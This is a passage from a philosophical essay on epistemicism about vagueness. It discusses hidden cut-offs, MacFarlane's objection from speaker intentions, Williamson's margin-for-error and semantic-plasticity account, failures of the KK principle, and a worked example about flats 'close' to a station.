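John Burgess objected to the strategy with a patch of colour between red and orange. If the rival treats both "That patch is red" and "That patch is orange" as indeterminate, the epistemicist has to call both false, but Burgess says the patch must be one or the other. Weatherson replies that an epistemicist is committed only to the patch being red or not red, and that there may be colours strictly between red and orange. If we apply the default only to simple sentences and work out the rest by ordinary logic, "That patch is red" is false and "That patch is not red" is true.

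Weatherson's own counterexample is harder to avoid. It is vague which atoms at the foot of Kilimanjaro belong to the mountain, so it is vague exactly how much Kilimanjaro weighs. Sentences of the form "Kilimanjaro has mass m", each with a different exact mass, are all simple sentences. On the rival view, none of them is true, so they are all false by default. But Kilimanjaro has some exact mass, and an epistemicist has to say that one of the sentences is true.

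Everyday pairs of words can cause a similar problem. A room is vacant if and only if it is not occupied, and "vacant" and "occupied" both look like simple words. If a lodger has half moved out and usage is evenly balanced, the default seems to make the room neither vacant nor occupied. An epistemicist could say that one word is basic and the other just means its negation, but would then have to say which is basic, and our use of the words doesn't obviously decide that.

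Dorr asks whether we could stand in exactly the same relation to two candidates for the name "Kilimanjaro", even though it refers to only one of them. He also mentions a mathematical case from Robert Brandom. Mathematicians use "i" for a square root of −1. But −1 has two square roots, i and −i, and if we swapped them everywhere, so that 2 + 3i became 2 − 3i, every true equation would stay true, so nothing in the algebra favours one root over the other. The default doesn't help here, because the choice is between two roots, not between applying a word and withholding it. If "i is this root" and "i is that root" were both false, i would not be a square root of −1.

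Since "i" is not a vague word, an epistemicist could admit that nothing settles which square root of −1 it stands for, and still apply the theory to words like "close". This is probably the right response, but it means accepting that the way people use a word can leave open which of several candidates it refers to, even when they use it successfully every day. We then need a reason to think that this never happens with vague words.

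### What speakers mean by "large"

MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, argues that hidden boundaries could play no part in communication. He starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that to mean something, you have to intend your audience to recognise your intention. If you gasp at some news so that your boss will think you hadn't heard it, you don't mean anything by the gasp, because the trick works only if your boss doesn't notice what you are doing. MacFarlane takes Grice's idea to imply that a speaker who asserts something intends everyone in the conversation to know what they would be accepting if they accepted the assertion.

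Epistemicists can agree that we understand "The Willis Tower is taller than the Empire State Building" without knowing either building's height, because we can identify the second height as that of the Empire State Building. In the same way, we might understand "George is tall" to mean that George's height is above the threshold for tallness, whatever that is.

The difficulty comes from the freedom that speakers have with such words. A child may be tall for a second-grader and not tall for a person, but some freedom remains even after we fix the comparison. In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane imagines eleven apples on a table, labelled A to K in order of decreasing size. The first five are 92, 85, 84, 83 and 80 millimetres across, and the smallest is 52. Someone who says "Give me the large apple" will get A, and someone who says "Give me the four large ones" will get A, B, C and D. Both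 requests are reasonable and concern the same eleven apples, so the comparison alone doesn't fix a cut-off for "large". Within wide limits the speaker chooses the cut-off, and listeners usually go along.

Yet speakers hardly ever use this freedom to settle on an exact cut-off. Someone who calls George tall for an American man may firmly intend to count men over 195 cm as tall and men under 185 cm as not tall, but be undecided about 192 cm. If the cut-off depends on what the speaker intends on this occasion, and the speaker has no particular cut-off in mind, there is none for the audience to recognise. MacFarlane concludes that a theory of meaning should do without hidden cut-offs, and he directs the argument at both epistemicism and theories with truth-value gaps.

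An epistemicist may answer that the audience can identify the cut-off as "the one that governs this conversation". MacFarlane thinks this description is not informative enough. If I say "That's a nice one" and give you no clue which thing I mean, you have not understood me, even though you can describe it as "the thing you just referred to". We can identify the Empire State Building without relying on the sentence we are trying to understand, but we can't identify the cut-off that way.

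A more careful answer doesn't require the listener to identify the cut-off. A listener who accepts that an apple is large accepts that one of a long list of alternatives is true: either the cut-off is 83 millimetres and the apple is at least 83 millimetres across, or the cut-off is 84 and the apple is at least 84, and so on. The listener can understand the whole list without knowing which alternative is true. MacFarlane objects that this still requires us to think of a single cut-off governing the conversation, which he regards as a fiction. But an epistemicist already believes in that cut-off, so the objection will persuade only those who accept the rest of the argument.

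Epistemicists could also deny that speakers have so much freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Vagueness* entry holds that speakers have no literal discretion over vague words, and contrasts this with the choice between two correct spellings. A professor who writes "judgment" and learns that "judgement" is also correct has no reason to take anything back. If you call a ferry seaworthy and then learn that it is a borderline case, you have to take that back, or at least become less confident. This is a fair point about borderline cases under a settled standard, but the two requests for apples set different standards, and neither speaker seems to have said anything false. MacFarlane grants that people sometimes let a useful falsehood pass, but he sees nothing in the ordinary meaning of "large" that would make one request correct and the other a mistake.

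I think the best answer is to extend epistemicism to intentions. People can intend things in vague terms, and an epistemicist will say that a vague intention has an exact content that the person cannot state. Williamson made a similar point about the word "here" in reply to Schiffer, who complained that a speaker who says "It's raining here" has no way of picking out one exact region. Williamson said that we can refer to a thing without being able to trace its boundaries, and gave the example of "this galaxy". So the speaker with the apples could mean something exact by "large" without having a number in mind.

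This would explain how one person can mean something exact, but MacFarlane's argument concerns what two people share. With a word like "tall", both can rely on a whole community's practice to give them the same meaning. At the table, the standard depends on what these two people are doing this afternoon. If meaning is as plastic as Williamson says, small differences between their dispositions could give them different cut-offs, and neither would ever find out. An epistemicist can reply that the conversation as a whole fixes one cut-off for both, but a few remarks about a few apples are much less than the vast pattern of use that made a hidden boundary believable. MacFarlane's argument is therefore strongest against cut-offs that belong to a single conversation, and weaker against a boundary that a whole community's practice might fix.

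In MacFarlane's view, the people at the table do share a set of limits. They may all know that somebody has called apple B large, that somebody has called apple E not large, and that nobody objected. Calling C large is then partly proposing a plan for using the word, and if they adopt the plan, they narrow the limits by decision, not discovery. MacFarlane can still keep classical logic. He can accept that either C is large or it isn't, and even that the claim is either true or false, because he thinks our use of "true" and "false" depends on the same unfinished plans. So he could agree with Williamson that the claim about the flat at 650 metres is true or false, and still deny that there is a cut-off for a verifier to find.

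## How do margins for error make the boundary unknowable?

In a passage that Wright quotes, Williamson grants that an epistemicist should explain why the methods that give us knowledge in clear cases, such as a flat that is 100 metres from the station, fail in borderline ones. His explanation starts from a kind of ignorance unrelated to vagueness.

### Estimating a crowd

*Brute Ignorance*, a paper about the limits of what we know about our own knowledge, adapts an example of Williamson's. Aron glances at the audience in a theatre and estimates that there are 100 people. His eyesight isn't perfect, and he may have missed some people or counted others twice. Even if there are exactly 100, he can't know it from a glance. He does know that there are more than ten and fewer than a thousand, so he has inexact knowledge of the crowd's size.

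Even if Aron's estimate happens to be right, it isn't knowledge, because he could easily have been wrong. There could easily have been 99 people, and the theatre would have looked the same from where he stood, so he would have made the same estimate. Williamson holds that only safe beliefs count as knowledge. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, which means that the believer does not go wrong in any situation that could easily have come about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* places this idea in a longer search for a condition that excludes beliefs that are true by luck. Robert Nozick had earlier proposed a condition called sensitivity, which says that you know something only if you would not have believed it, by the same method, had it been false.

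The margin-for-error principle applies this to quantities. If you know something about a quantity, it would still have been true if the quantity had been slightly different. How slightly depends on the method. If Aron's glance has a margin of 20 people and the crowd has 100, he can know that there are at least 80, because that is true of every crowd from 80 to 120. He can't know that there are at least 81, because a crowd of 80 is within the margin. If he counted heads in a photograph, the margin would shrink, perhaps to nothing.

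The principle follows from safety only if the crowd could easily have been a little smaller or larger, and only if Aron would then have believed the same thing. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that in some cases of inexact knowledge the quantity is the same in every nearby situation. If the theatre always admits exactly 100 people, there could not easily have been 99, but that does not improve Aron's eyesight.

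### Why a tape measure does not help

The ordinary margin principle explains part of our ignorance when we apply a vague word by eye. Wright sets out the argument for a row of colour patches that runs gradually from red to orange, where we can barely tell neighbouring patches apart. To know where the boundary lies, you would have to know that one patch is red and that the next is orange. But you know by looking that a patch is red only if your impression is reliable, and it is reliable only if the patches on either side are red too. So you can never know by looking that a patch is red if the next one is orange, and therefore you can't know by looking where the boundary lies.

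We could say the same about flats if the checker judged distances by eye, since a flat at 650 metres looks much like one at 750. But the checker has measured the route, and would have got a different reading if the flat had been 100 metres further away. So a margin for error in distance can't be what prevents the checker from knowing whether the flat is close.

Dorr raises a more general difficulty. No margin-for-error principle in its ordinary form could explain why we fail to know a claim that is necessarily true if it is true at all. In that form, the principle is that if you know that P, then P is true in every situation sufficiently like your own. Suppose the cut-off for "close" is 700 metres. Then "A flat at 650 metres is close" expresses something true in every situation, because nothing could make 650 greater than 700. (The flat might have stood somewhere else, but the checker already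 knows where it stands.) So the checker's belief meets the condition automatically, however doubtful the checker feels. Dorr's own example is the claim that 100 grains can make a heap.

### How the word could have meant something else

In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson therefore distinguishes two ways in which the sentence "Jack is bald" could be true in one situation and false in a similar one. Jack might have more hair, which is a worldly difference. Or his scalp might be exactly the same while people use the word "bald" slightly differently, so that it stands for a slightly more demanding property, which is a semantic difference. Williamson proposes that vagueness blocks knowledge through nearby errors that involve a semantic difference and no worldly one.

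For the flat, the explanation goes like this:

1. The flat is 650 metres from the station and the cut-off is 700, so "The flat is close" is true.
2. If people had used "close" slightly more strictly, the cut-off would have been lower, say 640 metres.
3. The checker would not have noticed the difference, and would still have been willing to accept the sentence after taking the same measurement.
4. The belief that the checker expressed with the sentence would then have been false.
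5. So the checker's actual belief could easily have been false. It is true, but it is not knowledge.

The flat does not move at any point in this argument. Only the meaning of "close" changes, so step 2 depends on semantic plasticity.

The principle behind step 5 differs from the one about Aron. In Dorr's formulation, if you know something through a particular judgement, you judge truly in every sufficiently similar situation in which you make that judgement. The judgement has to stay the same, but its content may change. This makes believing something look rather like silently saying a sentence to yourself, which not everyone will accept. Dorr mentions another version, on which a belief is knowledge only if the mechanism that caused it could not easily have caused a false one. Ofra Magidor and Stephen Kearns have criticised the whole appeal to safety. The explanation also depends heavily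 on step 3.

There is a reason for Williamson's change to the definition of safety that is independent of vagueness. Suppose someone guesses that a mathematical claim is true, and it is. The claim could not have been false, so neither could the belief in it, and yet a lucky guess at a theorem isn't knowledge. Williamson explains this by pointing out that the same person, guessing in the same way, could easily have believed a different mathematical sentence that was false. So a useful safety condition has to cover cases in which a similar belief would have had a different content. The difference in content is much larger in the mathematical case, though. The guesser can tell the two sentences apart, whereas the checker can't tell a meaning with a cut-off of 700 metres from one with a cut-off of 640.

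The coach could supply the height rule, but nobody can supply the knowledge the checker lacks here. Every other competent speaker lacks it too, including the people whose use of the word fixes its meaning.

### What "definitely" means

Epistemicists use the word "definitely" to mark the claims that escape this obstacle. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?*, a paper by Mahtani, defines the word precisely. We hold the facts fixed, including the distance of every flat, and consider different exact interpretations of the language. The correct interpretation is the one that our use of the language actually determines. Another interpretation is near it if it could easily have been correct without our noticing any difference. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on the correct interpretation and on all the nearby ones. A case is borderline if the sentence about it is neither definitely true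 nor definitely false.

Now suppose the actual cut-off for "close" is 700 metres, but slightly different use of the word could easily have fixed it anywhere from 600 to 800. Nobody in the example knows these numbers. Any flat up to 600 metres away, such as one at 580, is close on all of these cut-offs, so it is definitely close. A flat at 850 metres is definitely not close, like any other flat beyond 800, because none of the cut-offs would include it. The flat at 650 is close because the actual cut-off is 700. But it would not have been close if the cut-off had been 640, so it is not definitely close, and the checker can't know that it is close.

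Yli-Vakkuri notes that epistemicism can take over the formal machinery of supervaluationism and reinterpret it. If a supervaluationist treats the same cut-offs, from 600 to 800 metres, as the precisifications of "close", the two theories classify flats in closely related ways:

| Distance of the flat | "The flat is close": epistemicism | "The flat is close": supervaluationism |
|---|---|---|
| up to 600 m | true, and we can know it | true |
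| over 600 m, up to 700 m | true, but we cannot know it | neither true nor false |
| over 700 m, up to 800 m | false, but we cannot know it | neither true nor false |
| beyond 800 m | false, and we can know it | false |

Epistemicists draw the extra line at 700 metres because they treat one interpretation as correct. Supervaluationists define truth as truth on every precisification, whereas epistemicists think a claim can be true without meeting that standard, and that meeting it shows only that vagueness does not stop us from knowing the claim.

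A claim can be definitely true without anybody knowing it. Magidor points out in *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness* that this is so for some exactly stated mathematical truths. For an epistemicist, though, any claim we know must be definitely true, because we can't know the answer in a borderline case. The checker in this example knows every distance and reasons well, so we can treat "definitely close" and "the checker can know that it is close" as equivalent.

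A sentence can also be definitely true when its parts are not. "Either the flat at 650 metres is close or it is not" is true on every interpretation, and so is "If the flat at 650 metres is close, then so is one at 640". A checker can therefore know much about how borderline claims are related without knowing which are true.

The definition also explains some ignorance that the argument about colour patches does not. Wright observes that we don't know where the cut-off is and also can't rule out many of the places where it isn't. In the example, flats at 650 and 651 metres are both close, so the cut-off does not fall between them, but nobody can know this. The argument about patches shows only that nobody can know that one patch is red and its neighbour is not. On the semantic version, use could easily have fixed the cut-off at exactly 650, which would have made "Flats at 650 and 651 metres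 are both close" false. The sentence is therefore not definitely true, and we can't know it.

This definition works only if we hold the facts fixed. Suppose a flat is 300 metres from the station, but the developer nearly built it 900 metres away. In one possible situation, people use "close" slightly differently and the flat is at 900 metres. If we judged "The flat is close" by the facts of that situation, it would be false, and the flat at 300 metres would not be definitely close, which is clearly wrong. Yli-Vakkuri reports that Michael Caie distinguishes defining "definitely" in this way from a definition that applies each nearby meaning to the actual facts. The second definition gives the right answer here because 300 metres is below every nearby cut-off.

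But meaning and facts can't always be separated. Consider "'The flat is close' is true if and only if the flat is close", said of the flat at 650 metres. How people use "close" affects the meaning of the right-hand side, but it is also one of the facts that the left-hand side describes. If we change the cut-off to 640 metres on the right but keep the actual facts about English on the left, the left-hand side is true and the right-hand side is false. A truism that Williamson relies on in his argument for bivalence would then fail to be definite. Williamson admits that his account simplifies by treating differences in meaning and differences in fact as independent. He hopes to explain the borderline status of simple sentences first and then use that explanation for more complicated ones, as scientists do with models. That seems reasonable for a claim like "The flat is close", which does not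 mention any words.

Magidor raises a related problem for the widely accepted rule that if one claim is definite, and it is definite that a second holds if the first does, then the second is definite too. Applied to the flats, her counterexample starts with the claim that "close" refers to being at most 700 metres away. If it does, then a flat is close if and only if it is at most 700 metres away, and we can know this conditional from our understanding of "refers". Yet it is surely borderline whether a flat is close if and only if it is at most 700 metres away. So if the starting claim is definite, the rule fails. Magidor argues that it is definite, although nobody can know it. Williamson denies that it is definite, because he thinks "refers" is semantically plastic too. The dispute matters for the logic of "definitely", but it doesn't affect the calculations with distances, because none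 of them uses a premise about what "close" refers to.

### Knowing without knowing that you know

Margins for error make the KK principle fail. This is the natural idea that if you know something, you also know that you know it, or at least could know this if you thought about it. In the theatre example, with 100 people in the audience and a margin of 20, Aron knows that there are at least 80. For all he knows, there are exactly 80, and if there were, he would know only that there were at least 60. So he knows that there are at least 80 without knowing that he knows it.

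The argument assumes that Aron knows how large his margin is and draws the consequences of what he knows. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, thinks Williamson's argument of this kind is fallacious, because a margin limits what somebody learns from an inexact observation, not everything they know.

For the flats, the same reasoning uses nearby cut-offs in place of nearby crowds. Suppose that the margin is always 100 metres, so that whatever the cut-off had been, any cut-off within 100 metres of it would have been nearby. Consider a flat at 550 metres:

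1. The actual cut-off is 700, so the nearby cut-offs run from 600 to 800. The flat at 550 is close on all of them. So the checker can know that it is close.
2. To know that they know this, the checker needs "The flat is definitely close" to be true on every nearby cut-off, including 600.
3. If the cut-off had been 600, the nearby cut-offs would have run from 500 to 700.
4. A flat at 550 metres is not close on a cut-off of 500. So if the cut-off had been 600, the flat would not have been definitely close.
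5. So the checker can know that the flat is close but cannot know that they know it.

The KK principle fails here because nearness is not transitive. A cut-off of 600 is near 700, and 500 is near 600, but 500 is not near 700. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, proves that in models of this kind the principle fails exactly when nearness is not transitive. To see why, suppose that B is near A and C is near B, but C is not near A. Take the claim that the cut-off is one of those near A. If the cut-off is A, we can know this claim, because it is true on every nearby cut-off. If the cut-off were B, we could not know it, because C would then be nearby, and the claim is false if the cut-off is C. Since B is near A, it follows that if the cut-off is A, we can't know that we know the claim. Conversely, if nearness were transitive, everything near B would also be near A, so whatever we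 could know if the cut-off were A, we could also know if it were B. This holds for every B near A, so we could always know that we knew.

Each further level of knowledge requires the flat to be another 100 metres from the cut-off. The checker can know that a flat is close if it is at most 600 metres away, and can know that they know it if it is at most 500 metres away. A third level requires the flat to be at most 400 metres away, and k levels require it to be at most 700 − 100k metres away. On the other side of the cut-off, k levels of knowledge that a flat is not close require it to be more than 700 + 100k metres away. Machina and Deutsch, in *Vagueness, ignorance, and margins for error*, quote Williamson as accepting a result of this sort. Any number of levels is possible in principle, but each number "is available in a narrower range of cases than any lower number".

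With a constant margin, the levels of knowledge run out even for very clear cases. A flat at 100 metres allows six levels but not a seventh, because seven steps of 100 metres would bring the cut-off down to the station door. A flat at five kilometres allows 42 levels. This limit rarely matters in practice, since people hardly ever need to know that they know that they know something. But nobody can be certain of a vague claim at every level while the margin stays at 100 metres.

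There is no strong reason to think that the margin would stay the same size. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* argues that "definitely" is also vague. A meaning is nearby if it could "easily" have been correct, and epistemicists must say that "easily" has a hidden boundary too, which slightly different use could have moved. So the margin can vary from one interpretation to another. Suppose it were always half the distance between the cut-off and 500 metres. It would be 100 metres for the actual cut-off of 700, but only 50 for a cut-off of 600 and 25 for 550. The limits for successive levels of knowledge would then be 600, 550, 525 and so on, always above 500. A flat at 500 metres would be definitely close at every level, whereas with a constant margin of 100 metres it would be definitely close at only two.

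The varying margin also means that one cut-off can be near another without the second being near the first. If the margin is 100 metres at 700 but 50 metres at 600, then 600 is within the margin of 700, but 700 is not within the margin of 600. Mahtani compares two people who live five miles apart and disagree about what counts as living near somebody. The first counts anyone within ten miles and the second only people within one mile, so the first would agree that she lives near the second, but the second would not agree that she lives near the first. This undermines Williamson's argument that if "definitely close" has borderline cases, there must be vagueness at every higher level, however many times we add "definitely". The argument assumes that whenever one thing is near another, the second is also near the first, though Williamson left open whether this is true. The loss of exactly 100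 metres per level therefore depends on a simplification, and only the failure of the KK principle is common to both versions of the example.

Williamson uses an unmarked clock face to show how badly the KK principle can fail. Its single hand can point to any of a great many positions, and you see it from a distance, so you can place the hand only to within h positions on either side. The strongest thing you know is that the hand is in a particular interval of 2h + 1 positions. The true position is in the middle of that interval. If the hand were anywhere else in the interval, your knowledge would cover a different interval, and you would not know that the hand was in this one. So if all the positions in the interval are equally likely on your evidence, the chance on that evidence that you know the hand is in this interval is only 1 in 2h + 1, even though you do know it. When h is 10, the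 chance is 1 in 21. Dividing the dial more finely increases h, so we can make the chance as small as we like.

That calculation assumes you know exactly how wide the margin is. If you don't, the chance need not be so small. Williamson argues that it will still be no better than even, provided that, on your evidence, the margin is as likely to be wider than it actually is as narrower. In either case, you can know something while your evidence gives you no reason to be confident that you know it.

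Some failures of the KK principle don't come from a margin for error. *Brute Ignorance* gives the example of Nora, whose class meets 100 times in one of two rooms. Her timetable lists the room for every date, but she learns from an email that it is wrong about exactly one of them. She still seems to know where the class will meet on at least some dates, but she can't tell which. No buffer separates the safe dates from the unsafe ones, because her evidence is equally good for every date. Distances, by contrast, are ordered, and a flat further from the cut-off is a safer case.

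### A program with a fixed line

Suppose that somebody builds a program that accepts the claim that a flat is close at every distance up to a fixed line, and withholds a verdict beyond it. The program is sound if its line is at or below the cut-off, because then it accepts only flats that are close. It is complete if its line is at or above the cut-off. With the cut-off at 700 metres and a constant margin of 100, different lines give these results:

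| Line | Is the program sound? | True claims it fails to accept | Can its owner know that it is sound? | Can its owner know that they know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 m | no | none | no | no |
| 700 m | yes | none | no | no |
| 650 m | yes | those over 650 m, up to 700 m | no | no |
| 600 m | yes | those over 600 m, up to 700 m | yes | no |
| 500 m | yes | those over 500 m, up to 700 m | yes | yes |

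The program with its line at 650 metres never accepts a false claim. But if people had used "close" a little more strictly, so that the cut-off was 640 metres, the same program would have accepted false claims about flats between 640 and 650 metres away, and its owner would have noticed nothing wrong. So although the program is sound, its owner can't know that it is.

Moving the line back to 600 metres removes this risk, because the program is then sound on every nearby cut-off. The owner can know that the program is sound, but can't know that they know. If the cut-off had been 600, a cut-off of 500 would have been nearby, and a program that accepted flats up to 600 metres would no longer have been safe to trust. With the line at 500, the owner can also know that they know, but the program no longer accepts true claims about flats between 500 and 600 metres. Knowing that they know that they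 know would require a line at 400.

Anyone can read the program's threshold, 650, in the code. But whether the program is sound depends on how 650 compares with the cut-off for "close", which appears in neither the code nor any formal specification.

Testing the program on examples does not solve the problem either. Suppose the owner collects flats people know to be close and flats people know not to be close. All the close ones are within 600 metres and all the others are beyond 800. A program with its line anywhere from 600 to 800 metres accepts all the close flats and none of the others. So a program with its line at 650, which is sound, gets the same test results as one with its line at 750, which isn't. To tell them apart, the owner would need a flat between 700 and 750 metres with a reliable label, which nobody can supply.

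The owner also can't set the program's line at the furthest distance they can know to be sound. If they knew that this distance was 600 metres and that the margin was 100, they could add the two numbers and get the cut-off, which they can't know. So they can't know exactly where their own knowledge of "close" stops. They can move the line towards the station until they are comfortable with it, but they can't tell how many true claims they gave up in the last few metres. On this account, Chrysippus's advice to stop answering well before the doubtful questions makes sense.

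The same holds for rejections. A program that also rejects claims could accept up to 600 metres, reject beyond 800 and give no verdict in between, and its owner could know that all its verdicts were correct. For the owner to be able to know that they knew this, the program would have to accept only up to 500 metres and reject only beyond 900. The range with no verdict would grow from 200 metres to 400.

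To know that the program accepts every true claim, an owner who cares about completeness would have to set its line at 800 metres or beyond, where it would also accept false claims about flats more than 700 metres away. So no line allows the owner to know both that the program is sound and that it is complete. Only a line at 700 metres makes it both, and an owner who chose that line by luck could not know that the program was sound or that it was complete.

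## Does the margin-for-error explanation succeed?

Suppose "close" has a cut-off, and that for walkers to the station it is 700 metres. On Williamson's account nobody can know this, because slightly different usage would have put the cut-off elsewhere without our noticing. This explains our ignorance only if knowledge requires safety even from errors that come from a change in what our words mean, and if every way of forming a belief about the cut-off is open to such errors. Critics have attacked both assumptions, and some epistemicists have looked for a different explanation.

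### Must a belief be safe from changes of meaning?

Magidor and Kearns (2008) grant for most of *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety* that vague words have cut-offs. They argue against a principle they call meta-linguistic belief safety, which says roughly that if you know something, you could not easily have used the same words to express a false belief. They present a series of cases in which someone's belief violates this principle but is still knowledge.

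Suppose a tennis club calls people "senior members" after ten years. Last night its committee voted on raising this to eleven, and the proposal failed by one vote. This morning Rosa, who joined ten and a half years ago and hasn't heard about the vote, reads the rulebook and concludes that she is a senior member. If one person had voted differently, "senior member" would have had a stricter meaning, and Rosa would have read the same page and drawn the same conclusion, which would have been false. But the rulebook is right and she has read it correctly, so it is natural to say that she knows she is a senior member.

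A defender of safety can reply that the danger had passed by the time Rosa formed her belief. Bogardus, in *Knowledge Under Threat*, makes this reply to three published counterexamples to ordinary safety, arguing that a belief can be safe even if the person was at risk of error just before forming it. The paper then offers a new counterexample meant to avoid this fault. The reply is reasonable in Rosa's case, but it creates a problem for Williamson. Most of the usage that fixes the meaning of "close" is also in the past by the time a checker judges the flat. If last night's vote no longer threatens Rosa's knowledge, it is unclear why a slightly different history of English should threaten the checker's. Williamson could correctly answer that meaning also depends on what people are now disposed to say, but small differences in those dispositions would presumably move the cut-off less than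 a different history would.

Mario Gómez-Torrente thinks that Williamson's defence of his margin principles rests on an equivocation. One possible equivocation is in the phrase "the checker's belief could easily have been false". It may mean that what the checker believes could have been false, which is an obvious threat to knowledge, or that the checker could have used the same words to mean something else that was false. Only the second is true of the flat at 650 metres, since 650 could not have been greater than 700, and it is much less obvious that the second threatens knowledge. Williamson's example of the lucky guess at a theorem doesn't settle this, because the guesser could easily have accepted a different sentence, whereas the checker would have accepted the same sentence with a different meaning.

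Gómez-Torrente also derives unacceptable consequences from the simpler kind of margin principle, which compares neighbouring cases. A derivation of this sort needs only a tiny margin:

1. Suppose that if we know that a flat is close, then a flat one metre further out is close too.
2. Suppose also that we know this principle, know that we know it, and so on, and that we draw the consequences of what we know.
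3. If we know that we know that a flat at 100 metres is close, then we know that a flat at 101 metres is close, so a flat at 102 metres is close.
4. In general, k levels of knowledge about the flat at 100 metres imply that a flat at 100 + k metres is close.
5. The cut-off is 700 metres. So nobody can have more than 600 levels of knowledge that a flat at 100 metres is close.

Even for a flat that shares a wall with the station, there are at most 700 levels of knowledge that it is close. An epistemicist can reply that nobody needs that many. But nothing about that flat seems doubtful at any level, and it is odd that the vagueness of "close" should make it so. The alternative is to let the margin shrink below a metre somewhere, as it does if "definitely" is vague and the margin varies, but then line 1 is false as a general rule. The more careful kind of principle, which compares situations where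 usage differs, avoids this derivation. But Gómez-Torrente argues that, given some assumptions epistemicists accept, this kind of principle is compatible with epistemicism being false, and so cannot establish that cut-offs are unknowable.

### A speaker who keeps a word still

Magidor and Kearns also claim that their principle would not show cut-offs to be unknowable even if knowledge did require it. A puzzle by Adam Sennet suggests one way this could be so. As Domosławski (2024) sets it out in *The omniscient speaker puzzle*, the cut-off for "rich" in a certain community is $40,000. One member, Barney, knows every use of the word and how those uses fix its meaning. He wants the cut-off to stay where it is, so whenever somebody's remark would shift it, he arranges another that shifts it back. Jessica, who knows nothing about this, happens to believe that the cut-off is $40,000.

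Jessica doesn't know that she is right. She and her neighbours hesitate over people with about $40,000, just as we do, so "rich" seems vague for them. But the word's meaning could not easily have been different, because Barney would have corrected it. So semantic plasticity doesn't explain Jessica's ignorance, and whatever does explain it may also explain ours.

An epistemicist could insist that the meaning might easily have shifted, since Barney might have lost interest or chosen another figure. But Williamson admits that we cannot say how similar a situation has to be to count without relying on our judgements about knowledge. Whether a situation in which Barney changed his mind is similar enough then depends on whether we have already decided that Jessica is ignorant. Williamson thinks that a circular account can still reveal the structure of knowledge, such as the failure of the KK principle.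 That seems right, but such an account doesn't help with a disputed case like this one.

A better reply appeals to how Jessica reached her belief. If you glance at a tree with 10,000 leaves and guess exactly 10,000, your belief isn't knowledge, because the same way of guessing could easily have led you to say 10,001. This is so even if the tree could not have had any other number of leaves. Jessica is also guessing, and she could easily have guessed $40,001. Domosławski calls this the "non-ambitious" route, because it makes semantic plasticity only part of the explanation. On this view, we are ignorant because we cannot detect small differences in usage or tell how they affect meaning.

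Domosławski also considers replacing safety with a condition about what normally happens, and denying that "rich" is vague in Jessica's community. The denial is hard to believe, given how the community's members behave. The non-ambitious route is the most convincing of these replies, but it explains less than Williamson wanted. It explains why a guess about the cut-off isn't knowledge, which we already knew, but not why nobody can do better than guess.

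### Why is there nothing better than a guess?

Wright presses this point with a row of canes ranging from about five and a half to six and a half feet long, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the last. You cannot find the first cane that is at least six feet long by eye, because your eyesight has a margin for error of more than a sixteenth of an inch, but you can find it by measuring. A margin for error therefore explains why one method fails but doesn't show whether another would succeed. When a claim uses the word "close", the checker has already measured the distance, so Williamson has to add that nobody can find out exactly which property the word stands for.

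Wright then asks whether this is absolutely impossible. If it is, an epistemicist must explain why, and if it isn't, how we might find out. Williamson would reply that the meaning of "close" depends on an enormous pattern of usage in a way that nobody can survey. This is a reasonable answer, but the obstacle is now the size and disorder of the evidence, and the margin for error matters only because of that obstacle.

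Semantic plasticity can answer part of Wright's complaint that the margin explains too little of the borderline region. We cannot rule out many places where the cut-off isn't, and slightly different usage would have put it there. It is harder to explain why we have no idea what would justify even a tentative belief that "close" stops at 700 metres. A margin principle works for knowledge because knowledge already requires truth. Knowing that a flat is close requires that it be close, and the principle strengthens this by requiring that it still be close on nearby meanings. A justified belief can be false, so no similar principle holds for justification.

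For colours, Wright suggests a simpler explanation: it would be absurd to justify incompatible verdicts on two patches that look exactly alike. For flats, any reason a checker could give for calling a flat 700 metres away "close" would be just as good a reason for calling one 701 metres away "close", so nobody can justify placing the cut-off between them. Epistemicists, supervaluationists and intuitionists can all accept this explanation, and it does not rely on nearby meanings.

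Machina and Deutsch object that some kinds of vagueness don't fit the model of inexact knowledge. A crowd has a size, and a glance gives us a rough estimate of it. When we wonder whether a movement with rituals but no god is a religion, we needn't be estimating any quantity. Williamson can still say that "religion" might easily have meant something slightly different, but the comparison with the crowd, which made his explanation attractive, does little to support it here. Machina and Deutsch add that physics contains a kind of inexactness that nobody can remove and that physicists don't usually regard as ignorance.

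In *Williamson's master argument on vagueness*, Ray (2004) makes the more drastic charge that the argument defeats itself, and argues in three ways that its own principles undermine one of its premises. Ray also holds that the argument doesn't explain our ignorance and relies on a controversial assumption that Williamson fails to justify. The flat at 650 metres can illustrate how a problem of self-defeat could arise. To apply the explanation to it, we have to know that the cut-off could easily have been below 650, but "easily" is vague. If 640 is a borderline case of a cut-off that could easily have been correct, then by Williamson's own principles we cannot know that the explanation applies.

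An epistemicist has a reasonable answer to this version of the problem. For a flat at 699 metres, a cut-off of 698 is clearly near enough for the explanation to apply. Whether the explanation applies is doubtful only towards the edges of the borderline region, where it is also doubtful whether the flats are borderline.

### Trouble with "definitely"

Williamson also needs to distinguish ignorance due to vagueness from ignorance due to fog or a missing document. The word "definitely" is supposed to mark the difference, but it has strange properties.

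Williamson's own example uses "furze" and "gorse", two names for the same shrub. We can assume that they mean exactly the same thing and that somebody can understand either word without the other. Both are slightly vague, since it is unclear when the plant first evolved. "All and only furze is furze" is definitely true. "All and only furze is gorse" means the same, but people could easily have used one word a little more liberally than the other, so that it covered slightly earlier plants. The second sentence is therefore true but not definitely true.

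The meaning of a sentence therefore doesn't settle whether it is definitely true. We could say that "furze" and "gorse" differ in meaning, but then hardly any two words would be synonyms. Or we could say that "definitely" is partly about the words themselves, which fits Williamson's explanation better. It is still surprising, for anyone who checks claims, that replacing a word with an exact synonym could turn a claim we can know into one we can't.

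A further question is whether vagueness can stop at some level, so that "definitely close" has borderline cases but some longer phrase has none. Williamson's argument that it cannot depends on the claim that "definitely close" and "definitely not definitely not definitely close" always apply to the same flats. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?*, Mahtani's paper, replies that they need not do so if the margin varies. We can check this with the two margins that we have already used for "close", one constant and one always half the distance between the cut-off and 500 metres. The actual cut-off is 700 in both cases:

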